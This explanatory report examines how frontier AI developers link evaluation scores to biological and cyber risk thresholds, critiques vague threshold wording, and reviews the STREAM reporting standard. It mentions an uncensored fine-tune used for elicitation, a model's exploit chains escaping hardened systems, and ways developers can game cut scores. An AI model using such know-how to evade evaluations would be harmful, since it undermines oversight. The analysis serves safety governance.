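# Linking AI evaluation results to risk thresholds in safety standards

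## Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and the tests meant to detect them

AI safety standards and company safety frameworks set levels of risk or capability at which a developer has to act, for instance by restricting who can use a model or by guarding it better against theft. To find out whether a model has reached such a level, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. An evaluation yields a number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, but the level is usually described in words. Developers therefore have to make a series of judgements to decide whether a score shows that the model has reached the level, and they do not always state those judgements.

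### A sentence about novices and a score of 70%

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from its models. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Other companies define similar thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the thresholds of six firms in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found slight variations on one core idea.

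One of the tests OpenAI runs for this level is a multiple-choice set called Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, which it created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Some require facts that are obscure to anyone outside the field, and others require knowledge that people gain only by trying a laboratory protocol themselves.

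Suppose a model gets 70% of these questions right, close to the 69% that OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports for GPT-4o on a question set with the same description. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert scores for the test. The first is 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. The second is 80%, which the companion paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) defines as the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A model at 70% therefore scores higher than most individual experts but lower than the experts' pooled answers. Neither comparison includes novices or people using a model to make something.

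OpenAI did not later treat 80% as a dividing line either. In its April 2026 model report (the test results and conclusions a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI put GPT-5.5 below 80% on this test, excluding refusals, but still treated the model as High.

### The vocabulary of testing

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Evaluators cannot have people carry out the harmful steps, so they use a proxy task, which they can test safely in place of the dangerous activity. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices grow cells, assemble DNA and produce an adeno-associated virus, a common laboratory tool. Together these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

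Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using the model, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. Measuring it requires human participants. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. A multiple-choice test involves no user, so it gives at best indirect evidence of uplift. A baseline is the result against which a score is compared, and the 63% and 80% above are both baselines.

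Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. It can be extensive. Because anyone can download and modify gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker with money and skill. Before running the tests, it trained the model further to comply with unsafe requests, browse the web and use biology data from human experts.

A cut score is the score on a particular test that evaluators treat as evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers often call cut scores thresholds too. OpenAI, for example, proposes 50% on a protein-binding test as "the threshold for biorisk concern". But a model can reach either the cut score or the threshold in a standard without reaching the other, so it helps to use separate terms.

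### Four kinds of threshold

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds by what they limit: training compute, capability, outcome or risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure training compute easily and can know it before they have a finished model to test. It is a loose proxy for capability. More compute has so far tended to bring more capability, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and send evaluators many large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

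A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, above which a standard requires action. For the biology case, it might cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. Aviation regulators already limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can do so because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable history, and some of the failures they worry about have no precedent. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision can't be derived from test results.

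A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers required safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's sentence about novices is an example. An outcome threshold, the form Meta's framework uses, starts from a result that nobody should tolerate and scenarios that lead to it. Evaluators then ask whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible. The two kinds of threshold differ less than they seem to, because with both, evaluators end up asking what a certain kind of person could do with the model.

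Most developers use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve company policies. The Frontier Model Forum explains the preference as a compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is. But a capability threshold leaves out context. The same ability plausibly poses more risk in a model anyone can download than in one that only vetted laboratories can access.

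Some thresholds do not fit neatly into one category. Google DeepMind's first level for weapons uplift, in the version METR quotes, refers to uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". This is formally a capability threshold, but checking it requires estimating risk. More recently, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that the industry base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity seems to share compute's main advantage, which is that developers can measure it easily. It also seems to share compute's main weakness, because it measures text prediction in general and does not isolate a model's ability to help with a weapon.

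### Who writes thresholds and what a crossing triggers

Companies set most of these thresholds in their own AI safety policies. According to METR, the first such policy dates from September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The most common threat models in these policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

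Governments have begun to require thresholds but let developers word them. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. The Code has signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Both also affect what evidence a developer must produce. Compute also serves as a test of which models the law covers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to fit these laws, and notes that this document depends on legal compute thresholds while its Preparedness Framework does not.

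Crossing a threshold normally triggers safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model at the next level, Critical, needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted when this version came out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical. The gap began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then the company was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

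In addition to safeguards, nine of the policies METR surveyed set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These commitments are largely voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic replaced the policy METR surveyed in February 2026 and revised the new one three times by the end of May, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

### From intolerable harm to a decision

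Between the harm that a standard exists to prevent and the decision about a particular model lie seven steps. Each can fail separately.

1. Intolerable harm. Somebody decides which harm, at what likelihood, is too much. This fails if nobody fixes the likelihood, or if people work from different definitions. OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal framework.

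2. Threat model. Specialists work out who could cause the harm and where a model would help. They may leave out an actor or a route. The common biology threshold concerns novices, yet SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5 before release, singled out sophisticated planning by experts as a critical concern.

3. Threshold sentence. The developer condenses the threat model into a line or two, and the wording can miss its target. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Words such as "meaningful" leave further room.

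4. Capability to be measured. Evaluators pick out something that a test could capture, such as the ability to diagnose a failed experiment. But the sentence covers a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities worth testing, among them acquiring materials and releasing the finished weapon, and a model may be good at one and useless at another.

5. Test. Evaluators build or borrow proxy tasks. The danger here is low construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure the capability it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice question supplies the right answer among the options. A novice at a laboratory bench has to work out what to ask.

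6. Score. Evaluators run the model and count. Poor elicitation pushes the count down, and so do refusals. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound.

7. Decision. People weigh the score against a cut score and other evidence, then declare the threshold crossed or not. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group does this; it determined, for example, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not reach High. The cut score may be arbitrary, or the tests may disagree.

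These failures bias test results in different directions, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while a proxy task that omits the hard part of the real activity makes it look more dangerous.

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of how large the second error can be. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models selected for strong results on biology benchmarks. Benchmark scores alone would have suggested a clear advantage for the group with models. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people in that group had completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without models (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not detect a modest effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they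 estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. The models date from mid-2025, so the result should not reassure anyone about newer ones. But it does seem enough to show that a strong score at step 6 cannot by itself establish the novice uplift described at step 3.

The model's 70% score is therefore reasonable evidence of specialist knowledge but weak evidence about what a novice could do with it. More tests help, but someone still has to judge what the results mean together. GPT-5.5 scored above the median expert baseline of 22.1% on a virology test and below the pooled expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored 0.4% on the protein-binding test, where OpenAI had proposed 50% as the point of concern. These results could support either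 a High designation or a lower one. OpenAI kept the High designation it had given the previous model. If this was a mistake, it was the safer one, because it meant applying safeguards that the model did not need. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would.

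## How to find what a threshold leaves undefined

When the same test results could support two different decisions about a model, the problem may be the threshold rather than the tests. More testing won't show whether a model gives "meaningful" help if nobody has decided how much help is meaningful. Developers can often fix the threshold by rewording it, but the right fix depends on what is wrong.

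### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing parameters

A threshold is ambiguous if it has two readings and a model could meet one without meeting the other. OpenAI places a model at the High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations including by automating" whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. This could mean that a model must automate something to qualify, or that automation is only an example and a model that made human hackers ten times faster would qualify too. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the first reading and objects that AI might boost human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The objection mostly disappears on the second reading. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by publishing which reading it intends.

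Vagueness is different, because people can agree on what a vague sentence means and still face borderline cases. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. A fully patched network that staff monitor around the clock is hardened, and a forgotten server running ten-year-old software is not, but many real networks fall in between. Learning more about such a network won't settle whether it counts as hardened. Somebody has to set a cutoff, for instance by listing the defences a target must have, and that cutoff will be partly arbitrary.

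Sometimes a threshold omits a parameter it needs, and the author has to supply it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" without giving a baseline.

We can tell these defects apart by imagining two evaluators who have the same complete information about a model and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. If each can restate the threshold in words the other rejects, it is ambiguous. If they accept the same restatement but disagree about whether the model does enough to meet it, the threshold is vague. If they had different attackers or different dates in mind, the threshold is missing a parameter. A phrase can have more than one defect. "Meaningful uplift" has a vague adjective and no baseline, so a company that defined "meaningful" as "twice as fast" would still have to specify what the model's users are being compared with.

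### Seven questions for a threshold sentence

Evaluators can find most missing parameters, and a good many vague words, by putting seven questions to the sentence.

1. Which actor? A model can be useless to an expert and valuable to a novice, or the reverse, so the two call for different tests. The number of actors matters too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists as an open question whether to define uplift by what one attacker could do or by what a whole population of novices could do together.

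2. Which task? It might be a complete attack or one step, such as finding a vulnerability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, argue that companies focus too much on novel, spectacular attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in common ones.

3. How much help? Companies usually answer with "meaningful", "material" or "significant", and all three words are vague.

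4. Compared with what? The baseline could be internet search, an earlier model or a human expert. It also needs a date, because search engines and models improve.

5. How reliably? A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts sounds harmless. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the target notices the first failure and blocks the attacker, the chance stays close to 1%.

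6. With what resources? These include time, money, computing power and specialist tools.

7. The model alone, or the model with its safeguards and in a particular environment? A model that refuses dangerous requests may be very capable once someone gets around the refusals. The environment can mislead in the other direction. The Frontier Model Forum warns that cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which evaluators test AI agents, may have no defenders in them.

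### What the cyber thresholds specify

The table's wordings for Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft come from the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 collection of its members' cyber thresholds, and the companies may have revised them since. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used its Critical wording to assess Astra in September 2026. The last row is included for contrast because Magic, another AI developer, put numbers into its 2024 policy, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

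| Threshold | Actor | Task | Amount of help | Baseline | Reliability | Resources | Model or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Omitted | Whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Removes bottlenecks | "Existing" bottlenecks, no date | Omitted | Omitted | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies a broad goal | Zero-day exploits in "many" critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Model does the work itself | Not needed | Omitted | Unnamed tools, for exploits | Hardened targets |
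| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Omitted | "High impact" attacks | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Omitted | Only as part of expected harm | Omitted | Omitted |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | "Material" | Other public research or tools, no date | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
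| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | "Meaningful" | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert | Exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel strategies | "Meaningful" for the unskilled, "enables" for the expert | Omitted | "Effective" strategies, for the expert | "Well-resourced", for the expert | Hardened targets, for the expert |
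| Magic, Critical | Expert, or talented computer science undergraduate | Finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure | At least 10 times cheaper, for the expert | Cost without the model, no date | "Substantial chance", for the student | Three months and $1 million of computing, for the student | Omitted |

None of these companies gives a success rate. If a model completes a simulated attack in 3 runs out of 10, an evaluator can't tell from any of the wordings whether that meets the threshold.

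The gaps under "baseline" are probably more serious, because different baselines can give opposite answers about the same model. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new models with earlier AI models, including ones that anyone can download. Each release then looks like a small step, and companies may gradually come to accept a level of danger they would have rejected at the start. Suppose that a company's first model halves the cost of finding a zero-day compared with working without AI, and each later model halves it again. No release reaches Magic's tenfold reduction when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth makes the work 16 times cheaper than it is without AI.

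Amazon's baseline has this weakness if "publicly available research or tools" includes AI models. A fixed date avoids it. OpenAI gives no date for the "existing" bottlenecks in its High cyber threshold, but it does use fixed dates in its other two risk categories. It compares help with biology to the tools of 2021, and help with AI research to its own researchers' 2024 baseline. Over time, though, a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download will still count as a large improvement on the tools of 2021. A company can reasonably use either kind of baseline, but it has to choose, because a fixed one measures how much AI has changed the situation overall and a moving one measures what a particular model adds.

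Jackson and colleagues also object to unclear scope. They ask whether a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets can do so for a novice or only for an expert. A company that tests without experts may underestimate what experts could achieve with the model. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, which restated the High cyber threshold as "Tier 2", partly filled this gap by specifying an actor, "small organizations". But the same sentence also introduced a new vague phrase, "substantial capability uplift".

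The restatement also raises the question of how much harm the sentence represents. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, yet OpenAI uses nearly the same words for High and Tier 2, and the same words for Critical and Tier 3. One capability threshold is unlikely to be the right way to represent both levels of harm.

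Microsoft doesn't clearly separate its High and Critical levels. A model reaches High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone of low to medium skill who wants to carry out highly destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. It reaches Critical if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone of low skill who wants to find and exploit major vulnerabilities. Both definitions use the word "meaningful", and a model that helped an unskilled person find and use a serious zero-day would seem to fit both.

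DeepMind's sentence omits the most. Like the company's threshold for weapons uplift, it depends on an estimate of expected harm. The evaluator has to look elsewhere for the attacker, target and baseline needed to make that estimate. Jackson and colleagues class DeepMind among the companies concerned with highly skilled attackers, presumably based on other parts of its framework, since the sentence doesn't mention an attacker.

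OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can settle the meaning of vague words by applying them. The Critical threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, "without human intervention". OpenAI paraphrased the last condition as working "without a person guiding each step", which seems weaker, because a person could still choose the targets and restart failed attempts. Its announcement described a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also discovered two zero-days during a test built from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. OpenAI did not explain how many systems count as "many", but it judged that Astra had reached Critical, which suggests that it read the word cautiously. The company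 would now find it awkward to place a later model with similar results any lower.

Magic's "at least 10x" specifies how much a model must reduce cost, but it doesn't define cost, which could mean money or hours of expert labour. A model might also cut the cost of finding zero-days tenfold in cheap home routers and hardly at all in a phone's operating system. The sentence about the student is arguably a better example for other companies to follow because it specifies a skill level, a period and a budget, though "substantial chance" leaves the success rate vague.

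Other companies have put numbers on parts of their cyber thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework set a cut-off at more than doubling an operator's productivity on key tasks. The company later removed this cut-off, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

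### How common the problem is

Safety frameworks have gaps beyond their cyber thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and grouped them into four categories: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

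The overall scores cover much besides wording, including internal audit. The part most relevant to thresholds, risk analysis and evaluation, had a median score of 17%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% in governance but only 28% in risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but none seems to have written thresholds good enough to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

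These percentages are better evidence that the frameworks are unspecific than that the companies are unsafe, because Stelling and colleagues scored published documents, and a company may do more or less than it has published. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and the scoring involved judgement. The ideal they scored against comes from an earlier proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a reader who thinks AI companies should not imitate nuclear operators will be less troubled by a score of 18%. The researchers suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

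Vague wording can have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This plausibly gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since vague commitments are hard to violate.

### Two years of AI progress in one

Anthropic has documented how it fixed an ambiguity in its threshold for automated AI research. The February 2026 version of its policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's change log, readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

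An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what it means for AI progress to double in speed. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times more computing power and their algorithms become 3 times more efficient, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, and AI progress has doubled in speed only if one year delivers roughly an 81-fold scaleup.

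Now suppose instead that AI tools double researchers' productivity, and assume generously that two years of algorithmic improvement then fit into one. Algorithms become 3 × 3 = 9 times more efficient. Computing power still grows only threefold, because data centres take time to build. The total is 9 × 3 = 27, which corresponds to one and a half normal years, since 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27. This would cross the threshold under the productivity reading but not under the capability reading. The gap between the two readings would probably be wider in practice because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

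Anthropic chose the capability reading in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, and considered this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is fair if the company had always meant the threshold that way. But for an outsider who had assumed the productivity reading, the threshold would have risen, and the same model would have gone from above it in March to below it in April.

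Version 3.1 also counts an acceleration only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. A company that reached 81 by buying 27 times more computing power, with ordinary algorithmic progress, would not qualify. But "plausible" and "substantially" are still vague, and the baseline has become harder to observe. The quoted phrase from February referred to the years 2018 to 2024. The April definition compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, which the company has to estimate while its own staff rely on AI. The threshold also has a second route, which applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic did quantify this term, defining "competitive" as within a factor of five.

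The May 2026 revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3, is harder to follow because the change log gives only its purpose. The changes in wording are shown in a marked-up copy of the policy. The earlier threshold, in version 3.1, covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" past catastrophes like COVID-19. "Novel" appeared in the threshold's title but not in its description, so it was unclear whether a known agent capable of the same damage would count.

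### The case for open wording

Companies have reasons for leaving thresholds loose. The Frontier Model Forum points out that defenders patch old vulnerabilities while attackers find new ones, and that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A precise list of dangerous abilities could be out of date within months. Anthropic does not think it can specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

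Astra's results offer some support for this view. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen the material in training, and built a replacement from newer vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had written a particular ExploitBench score into its threshold, that score would no longer have separated strong models from stronger ones and might have partly reflected memorization.

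Developers can also game precise numbers without lying. A developer that wants to stay under a tenfold cost reduction can choose a baseline that already includes last year's model, or one that uses an expert who is fast without help. It can also stop improving its prompts once it measures a ninefold reduction. If the wording is vague, a developer can reach the conclusion it wants by deciding that the uplift was not "meaningful", and outsiders will find that harder to detect than a suspicious baseline.

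These arguments are good reasons to avoid fixing a number in a policy that is hard to change. They are much weaker as a defence of ambiguity, because nobody gains flexibility from a sentence that two readers understand differently. They also don't justify most of the omissions in the table. Amazon names a skill level, OpenAI gives a date for its biology baseline and Magic states a budget, all without needing to predict how attacks will evolve.

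When the right amount of help is likely to change, a company could keep the general word in its policy, publish a dated definition beside it, and revise that definition as threats change. It would need to explain each revision, because outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation unless the company gives its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic's entry for April 2026 is a reasonable model because it quotes the old phrase, sets out both readings and identifies the one the company meant.

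## What evaluation standards accept as relevant evidence

Evaluators who know exactly what a threshold means still have to choose tests and decide how to interpret the scores. Laws, codes of practice and technical guides can constrain how evaluators run a test, how the developer reports it, and what the result means for the decision about the model. For the model that answered 70% of the troubleshooting questions correctly, a rule about running the test might require evaluators to use a version that does not refuse. A rule about reporting might require the developer to publish the number of questions and the scores of human experts. A rule about meaning would require the developer to state whether 70% counts for or against the model having reached the threshold, and why.

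Rules for interpreting evaluation scores are rare, partly because the field is young. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (November 2024) were still proposing a taskforce to work on evaluation standards. General rules for interpretation are also harder to write, because whoever decides what a score means has largely decided what to do about the model.

### What STREAM requires in a model report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: three on relevance to the threat, nine on how evaluators built and graded the test, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on baselines and five on how the developer interpreted the results. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities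 and AI companies commented on drafts.

For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point for meeting a fuller version. Three of the criteria directly concern the link between an evaluation score and a risk threshold.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Name the capability that the test measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capability of concern | Also justify why the test suits that capability, and note any major limitation |
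| What a score can show | State whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Also give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether evaluators set them before or after running the test |
| What would have changed the conclusion | State which results or other evidence could have changed the conclusion significantly | Also state whether the developer registered this in advance, in public or with a credible third party |

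McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion on relevance with an invented model report. Its threat model is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to synthesise one of the most dangerous agents on the US government's control list. The developer assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so it would be worrying if the model gave them accessible PhD-level advice. The report then explains why a test of troubleshooting virology experiments is relevant to this threat, and acknowledges that the questions do not specifically cover pathogens that anyone has used as a weapon. A developer could not write a similar passage from most of the cyber thresholds discussed above, because many of them name no actor and nearly all omit resources. The criterion therefore gives developers some indirect reason to name actors and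 resources in their thresholds, although it applies only to reports.

The criterion on scores introduces two kinds of cut score. A result below the rule-out score is strong evidence that the capability is absent, and a result above the rule-in score is strong evidence that it is present. A test can have one without the other. In the invented report, a score below 60% rules out expert-level troubleshooting, but a higher score only means that more testing is needed. OpenAI's two expert scores for its troubleshooting test, 63% and 80%, would help it meet the criteria on baselines. To meet the criterion on scores, OpenAI would also have to explain what a result below, between or above them implies.

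A test may also have neither kind of score. If the developer discloses that the test contributed little to its safety assessment, the minimum is enough for full credit. This seems reasonable, since developers would otherwise have to invent score ranges for tests they ran only for background. But a developer could avoid giving score ranges altogether by describing every test as minor and resting its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. A separate criterion makes this harder by requiring the developer to explain how much particular evaluations contributed to the conclusion. A simple rule is enough, such as that the model has reached the threshold if it passes a given score on three out of five tests.

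The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion is about falsification. In the invented report, the developer had told the British and American government AI institutes in advance what would move the model into a higher risk tier. At least three of five conditions had to hold:

1. The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
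3. Testers who try to get around its safeguards succeed at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testing finds a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the stronger safeguards.

These numbers are made up, and McCaslin and colleagues do not defend them as the right ones. But the example shows that a developer can combine very different kinds of evidence under a rule fixed beforehand. Fixing the rule prevents the developer from deciding, after a disappointing uplift result, that uplift was never the important measure. The evaluation protocol *PREP-Eval v1.0* similarly uses pre-registration so that readers can see whether the analysis led evaluators to revise their goals.

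For full credit, however, a developer must state *whether* it registered its conditions in advance, which would seem to reward a developer that admits it registered nothing. This is because STREAM grades reporting and not the soundness of the test or the conclusion, which is its most important limit. A developer could declare that only a score of 95% would rule a capability in, add a brief and unconvincing justification, and still do well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, writing that a report can follow the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The benefit is that a bad cut score becomes visible, so outsiders can object to it.

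STREAM also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, in which people try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. If a threshold is worded in terms of novices, a novice uplift study is usually more direct evidence than any benchmark. A report could therefore score highly on STREAM while describing the better evidence poorly.

Developers may object that this much disclosure would help attackers or take up time before a release. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement. As for time, McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences would satisfy many of the criteria. That is probably true of counting the questions, but an organisation may take a long time to agree on a falsification condition, even if it is quick to write down.

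### What developers disclosed in spring 2025

Three model reports that predate STREAM give some idea of normal practice. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM's criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently and recorded their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, settling a few by majority vote. They also sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

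They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for answers graded by people and by a model. Of the 23, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation fully and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

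The figure of 16 overstates the industry's disclosure, because it takes the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports. Reporting on any single test met far fewer criteria. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different information. For versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. It is hard for a company to argue that such disclosures are impractical when a competitor has already made them.

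Some of the omissions could change a reader's view of a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report. A reader of the report alone would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about the trend.

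Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. One comparison was unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, adding the expert scores greatly changes what a reader would conclude about Gemini 2.5 Pro, from "somewhat better than the last model" to "about as good as an expert."

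The lack of falsification conditions matters more for thresholds than any of these omissions. If a company doesn't state which test results would have changed its decision, a reader can't tell whether any plausible result would have. The company may have based its decision on the tests, or it may have decided on other grounds and reported the tests as well.

All three researchers who made the comparison had helped to write STREAM, and they found that grading still required subjective judgement. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so typical reporting was probably worse. Because all three reports predate the standard, the results don't show whether developers have since adopted it.

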